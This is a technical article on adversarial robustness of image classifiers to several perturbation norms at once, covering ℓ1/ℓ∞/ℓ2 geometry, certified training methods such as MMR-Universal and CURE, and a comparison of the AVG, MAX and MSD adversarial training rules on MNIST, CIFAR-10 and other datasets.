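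### How much ℓ2 robustness follows

Robustness to both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbations implies some ℓ2 robustness. In their 2019 paper on provable robustness, Croce and Hein give one formula for the amount with an arbitrary classifier and another with a linear one.

For an arbitrary classifier, the guarantee stops at the edge of the union. The guaranteed ℓ2 radius is therefore the ℓ2 norm of the smallest perturbation that escapes both balls. To escape, a perturbation needs an entry larger than ε∞ and a total larger than ε1. The cheapest way to do this in ℓ2 is to put ε∞ on one entry and spread the rest of the total evenly over the other d − 1. This gives:

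ε2 = √( ε∞² + (ε1 − ε∞)² / (d − 1) )

With the usual CIFAR-10 radii, ε2 is about 0.218. The perturbation at this limit changes one value by 8/255 and each of the other 3,071 by about 1/255.

For a linear classifier, the guarantee covers the whole convex hull, and the largest ℓ2 ball inside the hull has radius:

ε2 = ε1 / √( ε1/ε∞ − α + α² )

Here α is the fractional part of ε1/ε∞. It has little effect on the radius, which is therefore close to the geometric mean √(ε1·ε∞).

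If an image with score s withstands every perturbation in both the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls, then by norm duality ε1‖w‖∞ < s and ε∞‖w‖1 < s. Since ‖w‖2² ≤ ‖w‖1·‖w‖∞, it follows that ‖w‖2 < s/√(ε1·ε∞), so an ℓ2 perturbation of size √(ε1·ε∞) changes the score by less than s.

On CIFAR-10, ε1/ε∞ is 382.5 and α is 0.5, so the radius is 12/√382.25, or about 0.614. (Croce and Hein's 2022 paper gives 0.6178, but the small difference doesn't affect their argument.) Robustness to the union guarantees less than half the usual target radius of 0.5, while a linear classifier with the same robustness would exceed the target.

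The same calculation for the other standard radii gives:

| Dataset | ε1 | ε∞ | ℓ2 radius from the union | ℓ2 radius from the hull | Usual ε2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0.3 | 0.46 | 1.74 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 8/255 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet | 255 | 4/255 | 0.66 | 2.00 | 2 |

On ImageNet, the hull radius matches the ℓ2 target almost exactly. On MNIST it is smaller than the target, so even a linear classifier that resists both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks could fail against ℓ2 attacks at the usual radius.

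The union guarantee weakens as the input dimension d grows, because a perturbation can spread the same total change over more values, but the hull radius doesn't depend on d. Croce and Hein calculate that the hull radius can be up to about 3.8 times the union radius for MNIST-sized inputs and 5.3 times for CIFAR-10-sized ones. The ratio is largest when ε1/ε∞ is √d.

### Testing the hull on a neural network

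Neural networks aren't linear, so robustness up to the hull radius is only a conjecture for them. E-AT, a training method that attacks the network only under ℓ1 and ℓ∞, relies on this conjecture for its ℓ2 robustness. Croce and Hein tested the conjecture by training with several pairs of ℓ1 and ℓ∞ radii that had the same hull radius.

One experiment used E-AT to fine-tune a separate copy of an ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18 for each pair of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 radii, with three passes through the CIFAR-10 data per copy. The pairs ranged from ε∞ = 16/255 with ε1 = 6 to ε∞ = 4/255 with ε1 = 24. The geometric mean of the radii stayed at about 0.62, while the ℓ2 radius guaranteed by the union of the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 balls alone ranged from 0.13 to 0.44. If the union determined ℓ2 robustness, the copies should have differed greatly in their robustness to ℓ2 attacks.

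Croce and Hein used the FAB attack to measure robust accuracy at a range of ℓ2 radii, and the curves were similar for all pairs. Small drops in robust accuracy coincided with lower accuracy on unaltered images.

This is good evidence that ℓ2 robustness follows the hull more closely than the union. But all the copies came from the same ℓ∞-trained network, which already classified 59.8% of images correctly under ℓ2 attacks of radius 0.5, so some of the similarity may come from their shared starting point. Similar curves also don't show that each image that withstands the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks withstands every ℓ2 perturbation of radius up to 0.62.

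The single-norm ResNet-18s allow a rough image-by-image check. Union accuracy equals ℓ∞ accuracy for the ℓ1-trained network and ℓ1 accuracy for the ℓ∞-trained network. So practically no image that withstood both the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks failed under the ℓ2 attack, which matches what follows from the convex hull for a linear classifier at a target ℓ2 radius of 0.5.

### A task where only mixtures defeat every classifier

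Tramèr and Boneh prove that a non-linear classifier can resist the union of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 perturbations and still fail completely against mixtures of the two. They use the artificial task with one strong feature x0 and d weak features, where each weak feature is normally distributed with mean yη. They set α = 2, so that η = 2/√d, and give the attacker an ℓ∞ radius of 1.5η and an ℓ1 radius of 3.

The mixed attack uses a third of the ℓ1 radius and two thirds of the ℓ∞ radius:

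1. The ℓ1 part has a budget of 1, which is exactly enough to move x0 from +1 or −1 to 0.
2. The ℓ∞ part has a budget of η per value, which is exactly enough to move the mean of every weak feature to 0.
3. The result is a strong feature of 0 and weak features that are pure noise, whichever label the example had. No classifier can do better than guess.

An attacker who must choose one of the two perturbation types has to leave more information intact than one who can combine them. Tramèr and Boneh's classifier outputs the sign of 3·sign(x0) + T, where T is the sum of the weak features multiplied by 2/√d. For an example labelled +1, T has mean 4 and standard deviation 2. Before the attack, x0 is correct 97.7% of the time.

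The ℓ∞ attacker can't change the sign of x0 but can lower T by 6, so the classifier is right if T was above 3 before the attack. The ℓ1 attacker can use slightly more than 1 of its perturbation budget to reverse the sign of x0 and nearly 2 to change the weak features, which lowers T by only 4/√d. The classifier is right in this case if T was above 3 + 4/√d. With 10,000 weak features, both conditions hold for about 68% of the examples whose x0 is correct, so the error under the union is about 33%.

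The published theorem bounds this error at 35% when d is at least 200. That is slightly too optimistic, because the proof assumes that the ℓ1 attacker needs a perturbation of size 2 to reverse the sign of x0, when a smaller one is enough. After correcting for this, the error is about 37.5% at d = 200, which is still better than guessing, and it doesn't fall to 35% until d is about 740.

No linear classifier could be robust to the union of the two attacks but not to mixtures of them, because its error is the same under both. The sign function limits the damage from the ℓ1 attack, but it gives no protection when a mixture sets x0 to zero and also erases the weak features.

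### Mixtures against trained networks

Tramèr and Boneh tested which case real networks resemble by attacking networks they had trained on the worse of two perturbation types for each image. For ℓ1 and ℓ∞ mixtures, their attack alternated between updating the two perturbations. For ℓ∞ and spatial mixtures, it tried random rotations and translations of reduced size, added an ℓ∞ attack with the remaining budget to each, and kept the most damaging result. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

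| Dataset | Perturbation types | Union | Mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 61.1 | 58.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ and rotation or translation | 65.7 | 56.0 |
| MNIST | ℓ∞ and rotation or translation | 83.8 | 62.6 |

They conclude that mixtures of ℓp perturbations are no stronger than the union, as expected if the network were nearly linear around each image. The 3.1-point drop fits that conclusion only roughly, since there would be no drop for a linear classifier and perfect attacks. If both figures come from the same 1,000 test images, as the set-up suggests, mixtures fooled the network on 31 more images, about 5% of those it had classified correctly under the union.

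Imperfect attacks make the drop hard to interpret. The additional search may have found perturbations inside one of the balls that the earlier attacks had missed, which would exaggerate the effect of mixing. The mixed attack probably missed some successful mixtures too, which would understate it. "Nearly linear" describes this network fairly, but "no stronger" is an overstatement. The experiment also covers only one network at fairly small radii (4/255 for ℓ∞ and about 7.8 for ℓ1), and a network can depart further from linearity in larger balls.

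The drops for spatial mixtures are much larger, and Tramèr and Boneh prove that such mixtures can be stronger than the union even against a linear classifier. Suppose an image starts with a score of 1.1, and the full ℓ∞ attack and the most harmful move, which shifts x0 by one position, each lower the score by 1. Either attack alone leaves the score at 0.1, so the image is still classified correctly.

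However, if the spatial attacker is allowed 49 positions, that move uses only two of them, or about 4% of the budget. The attacker can then add an ℓ∞ perturbation at 96% of full strength, and the score falls to about −0.86. Reducing an ℓp budget reduces its effect on a linear score proportionally, but reducing a spatial budget may not reduce its effect at all.

### Turning the geometry into a training penalty

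Even a nearly linear network gives no guarantee. Croce and Hein's 2019 method, MMR-Universal, trains a network to be exactly linear in a larger region around each training image, so that the hull formula can certify its robustness. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation in a given set changes the prediction, so a better attack can't overturn it.

The method applies to ReLU networks, whose hidden units output max(0, z) for some weighted sum z. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network is a linear function of the input. The input space therefore divides into regions with flat boundaries, where some unit's z is zero. Within a region, the boundaries between predicted classes are also flat.

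For an image x, one pass through the network provides what is needed to calculate the distance to each of these boundaries. In the ℓp norm, the distance is |z| divided by the dual norm of z's gradient. The certificate follows in three steps:

1. Let ρ1 be the smallest ℓ1 distance to any boundary, of a region or a class, and ρ∞ the smallest ℓ∞ distance.
2. No boundary cuts through the ℓ1 ball of radius ρ1 or the ℓ∞ ball of radius ρ∞. Since each boundary is flat, both balls and their convex hull lie on the same side of it.
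3. The prediction therefore can't change anywhere in the hull. Putting ρ1 and ρ∞ into the hull formula gives a certified ℓ2 radius, and a general version of the formula gives one for every other norm between ℓ1 and ℓ∞.

During training, MMR-Universal adds a penalty for boundaries that are too close. For a boundary at ℓ1 distance d1 and ℓ∞ distance d∞, the penalty is:

λ1·max(0, 1 − d1/γ1) + λ∞·max(0, 1 − d∞/γ∞)

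The γs are target distances, usually one to two times the radius used in testing, and the λs are weights. A boundary at three quarters of its target distance in both norms adds 0.25λ1 + 0.25λ∞, and one beyond both targets adds nothing. The method averages this penalty over all the class boundaries and over the nearest region boundaries, whose number falls from 20% of the number of hidden units to 5% during training. The penalty has no ℓ2 term because keeping these boundaries outside the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls also keeps them outside the balls' convex hull, which contains an ℓ2 ball.

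Croce and Hein compared MMR-Universal with ten other training methods on four datasets, including one of German traffic signs. They certified test images with two existing verifiers, programs that can also search beyond the linear region around an image. The figures are percentages, and the robust accuracies come from 1,000 test images.

| Dataset | ε1, ε2, ε∞ | Unaltered images | Union accuracy under attack | Certified union accuracy | Best certified result of other methods |
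|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1, 0.3, 0.1 | 97.0 | 87.6 | 79.2 | 0.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1, 0.3, 0.1 | 81.4 | 56.5 | 47.1 | 13.2 |
| Traffic signs | 3, 0.2, 4/255 | 84.0 | 48.4 | 47.6 | 19.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2, 0.1, 2/255 | 53.0 | 36.2 | 35.4 | 2.0 |

On CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, the certified accuracy is within one percentage point of the accuracy under attack, so the true union accuracy is known almost exactly, which is rare in this field. But the certified CIFAR-10 network was much less accurate than one with the same architecture that was adversarially trained on all three norms. The adversarially trained network classified 64.6% of unaltered images correctly and 42.9% under the union of attacks, though the verifiers could not certify any of its images.

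The radii are also small. On CIFAR-10 they are a sixth of the usual radius for ℓ1, a fifth for ℓ2 and a quarter for ℓ∞. The network had only two convolutional layers and one hidden layer of 100 units, and in 2022 Croce and Hein described their method as limited to small architectures and relatively small radii.

Certified accuracy can understate how well robustness transfers from one norm to another. One MNIST network, trained by another method for provable ℓ∞ robustness, had a certified ℓ∞ accuracy of 95.6% but a certified ℓ2 accuracy of 0%. Yet ℓ2 attacks caused errors on only 2.8% of the images. The network may well have been robust to nearly all ℓ2 perturbations of the size tested, but the verifier couldn't prove it.

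### Later certified training for several norms

The next deterministic method, CURE, certifies larger ℓ2 and ℓ∞ radii. Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024) introduced it in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*. CURE builds on interval bounds. An interval method replaces each input value with a range and passes the ranges through the network layer by layer. It certifies an image if the lowest possible output for the correct class is above the highest possible output for every other class.

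CURE finds an adversarial example under ℓ2 and another under ℓ∞, surrounds each with a small box of inputs, and trains on the resulting bounds. The simplest versions use the larger of the two losses, their weighted sum, or a different norm for each half of a batch. The full version, CURE-Scratch, adds a penalty that makes the bounds under the two norms similar for images on which the network is already certified as robust. It also keeps the parts of an ordinary training update that point in the same direction as the certified training update. CURE-Finetune applies the similarity penalty to a network already trained for ℓ∞.

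The table gives certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 at ε∞ = 8/255, ε2 = 0.5 and ε1 = 1, for a seven-layer network.

| Training | Unaltered images | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 51.8 | 36.3 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| ℓ2 only | 78.6 | 0.0 | 56.5 | 75.8 | 0.0 |
| Worse of the two losses | 51.5 | 33.9 | 19.5 | 21.6 | 16.8 |
| CURE-Scratch | 49.5 | 34.2 | 28.1 | 32.0 | 26.3 |
| CURE-Finetune | 40.2 | 30.2 | 30.8 | 34.8 | 29.3 |

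CURE-Scratch's certified ℓ∞ accuracy is only 2.1 points lower than that of ℓ∞ training, but its certified ℓ2 accuracy is half that of ℓ2 training. The extra penalty accounts for 6.8 points of CURE-Scratch's union accuracy, and the selected training updates account for another 2.7. Neither was necessary on TinyImageNet, a dataset of 200 classes, where training on a different norm for each half of a batch reached 23.5%, compared with 22.4% for CURE-Scratch and 12.9% for ℓ∞ training.

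The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 radii are the usual ones for CIFAR-10, but the ℓ1 radius is a twelfth of the usual size. At these radii, the convex hull of the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls contains an ℓ2 ball of radius only 0.18, so training on ℓ1 and ℓ∞ alone wouldn't be enough to cover the full ℓ2 radius, even for a linear classifier, which makes ℓ2 a sensible choice for training here. Jiang and colleagues call CURE the first deterministic framework for certified robustness to several norms, although MMR-Universal's certificates were also deterministic.

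Randomized smoothing offers probabilistic certificates instead, and works with much larger networks. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the winning class gets a share p of the votes, the certified ℓ2 radius is σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For example, if σ is 0.5 and p is 90%, the radius is 0.64. In practice, p is a conservative estimate from typically 100,000 votes, with a 0.1% chance of a false certificate.

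Gaussian noise suits ℓ2 and uniform noise suits ℓ1, so Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds*, took one vote with each. If the votes agree, their method reports the larger certified radius for each norm, and if they disagree, it abstains. Each of these radii protects only one of the two votes, so an attacker may still be able to change the other and force the classifier to abstain.

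Adding the uniform vote helped only modestly on CIFAR-10. For one network, it raised the average certified ℓ1 radius from 0.742 to 0.783 and left the ℓ2 average at 0.742. The two averages started equal because Gaussian noise alone gives the same radius in both norms, since an ℓ1 ball lies inside the ℓ2 ball of equal radius. Even the higher ℓ1 average is far below the usual ℓ1 test radius of 12.

Nandi and colleagues don't certify ℓ∞, the hardest of the three norms for smoothing. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) prove in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* that smoothing based only on such votes can't give useful ℓ∞ certificates beyond a radius that shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. More recent work still finds that the best type of noise depends on the norm. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) varies the strength of the noise across input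 values, and finds that the best balance of accuracy and certified radius comes from Laplace noise under ℓ1 and Gaussian noise under ℓ∞.

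## Training on the average, the worst case or the steepest of several attacks

Certified training gives guarantees but fairly low accuracy, so most multi-norm training is adversarial training with more than one attack. Each attack produces its own perturbed copy of an image, and the training method needs a rule for combining these copies. Tramèr and Boneh proposed two rules in 2019. AVG trains on every copy, and MAX trains only on the copy with the highest loss. In 2020, Maini and colleagues added multi steepest descent (MSD), which merges the attacks into one attack that can switch norms at every step.

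### What AVG and MAX minimise

Write Δp for the ℓp ball of radius εp, and n for the number of norms. The two objectives are:

AVG: min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ (1/n) · sum over p of max over δ in Δp of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

MAX: min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over p of max over δ in Δp of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

AVG and MAX both run a separate PGD attack within each ℓp ball. AVG trains on the average of the resulting losses, while MAX trains on only the largest. The AVG loss is therefore a proxy for average accuracy, and the MAX loss for union accuracy.

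A change to the network can lower the MAX loss while raising the AVG loss, or the reverse. Suppose the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks on an image give losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0, and a change would turn these into 0.4, 0.5 and 1.7. The MAX loss would fall from 2.0 to 1.7, because it depends only on the most damaging attack. The AVG loss would rise from 0.83 to 0.87, because the ℓ1 and ℓ2 losses rise by 0.4 in total while the ℓ∞ loss falls by only 0.3.

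MAX discards most of the attacks it computes, and Croce and Hein give this waste as the motivation for AVG. When the attacks' losses are nearly equal, the choice of which one to keep is also close to arbitrary.

The worst loss in a union of balls is the largest of the worst losses in the separate balls. Maini and colleagues point out that MAX would therefore train on the exact worst case for the union if every PGD attack found the worst perturbation in its own ball. MSD has the same objective as MAX and differs only in how it searches for the perturbation.

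### The first results

Tramèr and Boneh trained MNIST models against ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 perturbations (ε∞ = 0.3, ε2 = 2, ε1 = 10) and CIFAR-10 models against ℓ∞ and ℓ1 perturbations (ε∞ = 4/255, ε1 about 7.8). The percentages in the table are out of 1,000 test images.

| Dataset | Training | Unaltered images | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | AVG | 97.3 | 76.7 | 58.3 | 53.9 | 63.0 | 49.9 |
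| MNIST | MAX | 97.2 | 71.7 | 56.0 | 62.6 | 63.4 | 52.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | AVG | 91.1 | 64.1 | – | 60.8 | 62.5 | 59.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | MAX | 91.2 | 65.7 | – | 62.5 | 64.1 | 61.1 |

Both methods clearly beat training on a single norm, where the best union accuracy was 6.8% on MNIST and 53.1% on CIFAR-10. (A CIFAR-10 network that matched the best single-norm accuracy in each norm could have reached 66.2%.)

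The difference between AVG and MAX is much less clear. MAX leads by 2.5 points on MNIST and 1.7 on CIFAR-10, but each figure has a sampling error of about 1.5 points. MAX also has slightly higher average accuracy on both datasets, although that is the measure AVG targets. The small gap on CIFAR-10 may be partly because both networks reached 100% training accuracy. Once a network withstands all the attacks on nearly all its training images, both losses are close to zero and the two objectives hardly differ.

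On MNIST, neither method really minimised its objective, because both networks learned the pixel thresholding that masks gradients from ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. The gradient-based attacks used during training would therefore have missed many of the perturbations most useful for training.

With MAX, this failure probably reinforces itself. A masked ℓ1 or ℓ2 attack returns a low loss, so MAX selects the ℓ∞ example instead, and more ℓ∞ training encourages more thresholding. Consistent with this, Maini and colleagues had to stop training their own MAX network on MNIST after the fourth epoch because further training biased it towards ℓ∞ robustness and left it vulnerable to gradient-free attacks.

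### How MSD works

Maini and colleagues argue that the separate attacks in AVG and MAX are short-sighted, because each searches only its own ball even though the attacker may use any of them. MSD keeps one shared perturbation and lets the norms compete at every step:

1. Start from δ = 0.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ.
3. From this same δ, take one steepest step for each norm, which gives three candidates.
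4. Project each candidate onto the ball of its own norm.
5. Compute the loss at each projected candidate, and make the one with the highest loss the new δ.
6. Go back to the gradient computation, for a fixed number of steps.

The network then trains on the final x + δ. Maini and colleagues used 50 steps on CIFAR-10 and 100 on MNIST.

In a small example, the input has two values, which an attack changes by a and b, and the loss is 4a + 2b + ab. The ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks have radii ε∞ = 1, ε2 = 1.2 and ε1 = 1.4, and step sizes 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The gradient is (4 + b, 2 + a), which equals (4, 2) at the start, where a = b = 0.

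| Iteration | Norm | Candidate after the step | After projection | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ℓ∞ | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.6) | 3.96 |
| 1 | ℓ2 | (0.72, 0.36) | (0.72, 0.36) | 3.83 |
| 1 | ℓ1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 4.00 |
| 2 | ℓ∞ | (1.6, 0.6) | (1, 0.6) | 5.80 |
| 2 | ℓ2 | (1.64, 0.48) | (1.15, 0.34) | 5.67 |
| 2 | ℓ1 | (2, 0) | (1.4, 0) | 5.60 |

In the first iteration, none of the candidates leaves its ball. The ℓ1 candidate has the highest loss, so all three steps of the second iteration start from (1, 0), where the gradient is (4, 3). Each of these steps leaves its ball, and after projection the ℓ∞ candidate has the highest loss, so δ becomes (1, 0.6).

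The ℓ1 norm of (1, 0.6) is 1.6, so the shared perturbation has left the ℓ1 ball, which a separate ℓ1 attack could never do. Being able to leave a ball could help MSD move past a point where an attack confined to that ball would get stuck. Every iteration ends with a projection back into at least one of the balls, so MSD doesn't train on mixtures outside their union.

But choosing the best candidate at each step does not guarantee the best result. In this example, an ordinary ℓ∞ attack moves to (0.6, 0.6) and then to (1, 1), where the loss is 7. MSD needs a third iteration to get there. Maini and colleagues describe MSD only as "potentially stronger" than the separate attacks, and experiments are needed to show whether it is stronger in practice.

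### MSD's reported lead

Maini and colleagues used each of the three methods to train a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They used Tramèr and Boneh's radii for MNIST, and ε∞ = 0.03, ε2 = 0.5 and ε1 = 12 for CIFAR-10. They tested 1,000 images, with ten restarts for most attacks. The tests included PGD in every norm, three other gradient-based attacks under ℓ∞, seven other attacks under ℓ2 (including DeepFool, Carlini and Wagner's attack and the Boundary Attack), and the gradient-free Pointwise and salt-and-pepper attacks under ℓ1.

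| Dataset | Training | Unaltered images | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | AVG | 99.1 | 65.2 | 60.1 | 39.2 | 34.9 |
| MNIST | MAX | 98.6 | 51.0 | 61.9 | 52.6 | 42.1 |
| MNIST | MSD | 98.3 | 62.7 | 67.9 | 65.0 | 58.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | AVG | 84.6 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | MAX | 81.0 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | MSD | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

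MSD's union accuracy was 16.3 points higher than MAX's on MNIST and 12.1 points higher on CIFAR-10. MAX did better than AVG on MNIST but worse on CIFAR-10, which Maini and colleagues took as a sign that these two simpler methods are unreliable.

On MNIST, some of MSD's advantage comes from less gradient masking. The AVG network had an ℓ1 accuracy of 66.5% under PGD but 45.4% under the Pointwise Attack, while the MSD network had about 70% under both.

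MSD was also easier to tune than MAX and AVG. For each method, Maini and colleagues tried all 24 combinations of four ℓ1, two ℓ2 and three ℓ∞ step sizes on MNIST. They measured union accuracy under PGD in all three norms plus the Pointwise Attack. About 40% of the MSD runs exceeded 50% accuracy, while only 10% of the MAX runs exceeded 40%, and AVG was even more sensitive to step size. Nearly all the networks exceeded 50% against the gradient-based attacks alone, so most of the failures were due to gradient masking.

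Adjusting the relative step sizes reduced the number of thresholding filters in MSD networks but made almost no difference with AVG or MAX. This fits how MSD works, since a larger ℓ1 step makes it more likely to choose the ℓ1 candidate, so the step sizes directly control the balance between norms. AVG and MAX run a separate attack for each norm, and an attack that runs for many steps will usually reach the edge of its ball whatever its step size. However, the search covers only one small network on a dataset where masking is unusually severe, so it is weak evidence of how the methods compare on photographs.

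Maini and colleagues had to make other adjustments to get their best AVG and MAX networks. On MNIST, they trained AVG with an ℓ1 radius of 12 instead of 10, and gave the ℓ1 attack in MAX more restarts. On CIFAR-10, they reduced the ℓ2 radius to 0.3 for both methods and stopped MAX after 45 of the 50 passes through the data. They did not need to change the radii for MSD.

One comparison in the same paper already suggested that MSD's lead depended on who had trained the competing networks. Maini and colleagues trained an MSD network with Tramèr and Boneh's architecture, norms and radii for CIFAR-10. Its union accuracy was 63.2%, compared with Tramèr and Boneh's published 61.1% for MAX and 59.4% for AVG. The lead over MAX was only 2.1 points, even though MSD was tested without restarts, which probably favoured it.

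### Retraining all three under the same conditions

In 2022, Croce and Hein used each of the three methods to train models from scratch on CIFAR-10, with their usual radii (8/255, 0.5 and 12) and ten steps per attack. They measured robustness with the two versions of APGD and averaged the results over three runs.

| Network | Training | Unaltered images | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
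| ResNet-18 | AVG | 84.6 | 40.8 | 68.4 | 52.1 | 53.8 | 40.1 |
| ResNet-18 | MAX | 80.4 | 45.7 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 53.4 | 44.0 |
| ResNet-18 | MSD | 81.1 | 44.9 | 65.9 | 49.5 | 53.4 | 43.9 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | AVG | 82.5 | 45.4 | 68.0 | 55.0 | 56.1 | 45.1 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | MAX | 79.9 | 48.4 | 65.3 | 50.2 | 54.6 | 47.4 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | MSD | 80.6 | 48.0 | 65.6 | 51.7 | 55.1 | 46.9 |

MAX and MSD are now level. They differ by 0.1 points on the smaller network and 0.5 on the larger one, within the spread of up to 0.8 points between runs. They also stayed within about a point of each other when Croce and Hein used them to fine-tune three networks that were already robust to one norm. (E-AT, which trains only on ℓ1 and ℓ∞, reached 42.4% on the ResNet-18, between AVG and the other two.)

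AVG's union accuracy is 3.9 points below MAX's on the ResNet-18 and 2.3 points below on the WideResNet. In return, it has higher accuracy on unaltered images and under ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. Jiang and Singh explain this pattern by noting that AVG doesn't penalise the worst case, while training only on the worst examples moves the training data further from ordinary images. (Their own CIFAR-10 table reuses Croce and Hein's figures for these methods, so it isn't a second replication.)

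How the methods weight the norms also helps explain the difference. AVG always gives ℓ∞ a third of the weight. Croce and Hein tracked which attack produced the highest loss during MAX training and found that it was usually ℓ∞, three to four times less often ℓ1, and almost never ℓ2. Since ℓ∞ attacks are the most damaging at these radii, MAX's extra ℓ∞ training improves union accuracy but somewhat reduces robustness to the other norms.

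AVG targets average accuracy, but improves it over MAX by only 0.4 points on the ResNet-18 and 1.5 points on the WideResNet. For someone who cares about security, that gain does not make up for the lost union accuracy.

Croce and Hein also tested the WideResNets against eight attacks that none of them had been trained on, including stickers, frames around the image, snow, fog and elastic warping. The share of images classified correctly under all eight was 15.3% for MAX, 12.9% for MSD and 10.9% for AVG, compared with 8.6% for the best network trained on a single ℓp norm. All three methods gave some protection against these unfamiliar attacks, but not enough to rely on.

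### Why the lead disappeared

Stronger tests explain some of the change. Croce and Hein retested Maini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 MSD network and measured a union accuracy of 41.4% instead of 47.0%. Its ℓ∞ accuracy fell from 48.0% to 43.1%, and its ℓ1 accuracy fell by more. The retest used a slightly larger ℓ∞ radius (8/255 instead of 0.03), which may account for a little of the drop.

But MAX's rise from 34.9% to 44.0% must come from better training, since stronger attacks could only have lowered its accuracy. Retraining also improved MSD, but only from 41.4% to 43.9% on the same test. Maini and colleagues' MSD network was therefore probably better than their MAX network, as they reported, but their MAX network fell well short of what MAX can achieve.

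The weakness was almost entirely in ℓ1. Between the two MAX networks, ℓ1 accuracy rose by 9.2 points and union accuracy by 9.1, while ℓ∞ accuracy rose by only 0.8. The two groups trained MAX differently in several ways:

- **Radii and stopping:** Maini and colleagues used an ℓ2 radius of 0.3 and stopped after 45 passes. Croce and Hein used the full radii for 80 passes and kept the most robust version of the network.
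- **The ℓ1 attack:** Maini and colleagues' attack moved a randomly chosen number of values, between 5 and 20, at each step. Croce and Hein used SLIDE, which usually moves 31.
- **Number of steps:** Maini and colleagues ran each attack for 40 or 50 steps, and Croce and Hein for 10.
- **Network:** Croce and Hein replaced the usual activation function in the ResNet-18 with a smooth one.

Neither group varied these settings one at a time, so it is unclear which of them mattered. The smaller ℓ2 radius is an unlikely cause, because MAX almost never selects the ℓ2 example. More steps should have helped rather than hurt.

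The ℓ1 attack is a more likely cause, because MAX depends on the relative strength of its attacks. If the ℓ1 attack reaches even slightly less loss than it could, MAX will often select the ℓ∞ example and the network will get too little ℓ1 training. AVG doesn't have this problem, since it trains on an ℓ1 example for every image, whatever that example's loss. With the same ℓ1 attack, Maini and colleagues' AVG network had an ℓ1 accuracy of 54.0%, compared with 39.4% for MAX.

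On CIFAR-10, ℓ1 PGD reduced the MAX network's accuracy to 39.5%, while the gradient-free Pointwise Attack left it at 63.3%. With gradient masking, the Pointwise Attack should have done more damage than PGD, so masking doesn't fit these results. The network had too little ℓ1 robustness, as one would expect if MAX had rarely selected ℓ1 examples.

### A different pattern in another comparison

MSD kept some of its lead in the experiments in *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020). Madaan, Shin and Hwang trained WideResNet-28-10s on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street, with ε∞ = 8/255, ε2 about 0.5 and ε1 about 7.8. For Tiny-ImageNet, they used a ResNet-50 with smaller ℓ∞ and ℓ2 radii. The table gives union accuracies averaged over three runs.

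| Dataset | AVG | MAX | MSD | Best single-norm network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 34.1 | 39.7 | 42.7 | 31.5 |
| SVHN | 20.4 | 28.8 | 34.1 | 21.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 23.6 | 29.8 | 29.4 | 29.4 |

MSD leads MAX by 3.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.3 on SVHN, with a spread between runs of at most 0.5. This time, MAX was weaker under ℓ∞. On CIFAR-10, the MAX network's accuracy was 39.9% under ℓ∞ and 57.9% under ℓ1, while the MSD network's was 43.5% and 54.3%. SVHN shows the same pattern. Because ℓ∞ was the limiting norm, MSD's gain there raised its union accuracy despite the loss under ℓ1.

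So MAX favoured ℓ∞ too much in one group's experiments and ℓ1 too much in another's. Together with Croce and Hein's results, this suggests that MAX can match MSD when its attacks are well balanced, and that MSD is less prone to imbalance. The ℓ1 accuracies here are probably too high because the ℓ1 tests relied on SLIDE, EAD and salt-and-pepper noise. Madaan and colleagues' ℓ1-trained CIFAR-10 network also looks broken, with 80.7% accuracy under ℓ1 attacks and 0.0% under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks.

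On Tiny-ImageNet, MAX and MSD do no better than training on ℓ∞ alone. At the radii used there, a network that resists ℓ∞ attacks already resists nearly all the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks that Madaan and colleagues ran, so training on the other norms as well adds little robustness. On SVHN, AVG does slightly worse than training on ℓ2 alone.

### The unsettled case of MNIST

MSD has so far kept its lead on MNIST, but only in tests of the original networks. Croce and Hein tested Maini and colleagues' networks with the full attack ensemble and measured union accuracies of 48.7% for MSD, 20.3% for MAX and 21.1% for AVG. MSD's lead over MAX grew from 16.3 points to 28.4. Croce and Hein did not retrain any of the three on MNIST, so a badly trained MAX network could explain much of the gap there too.

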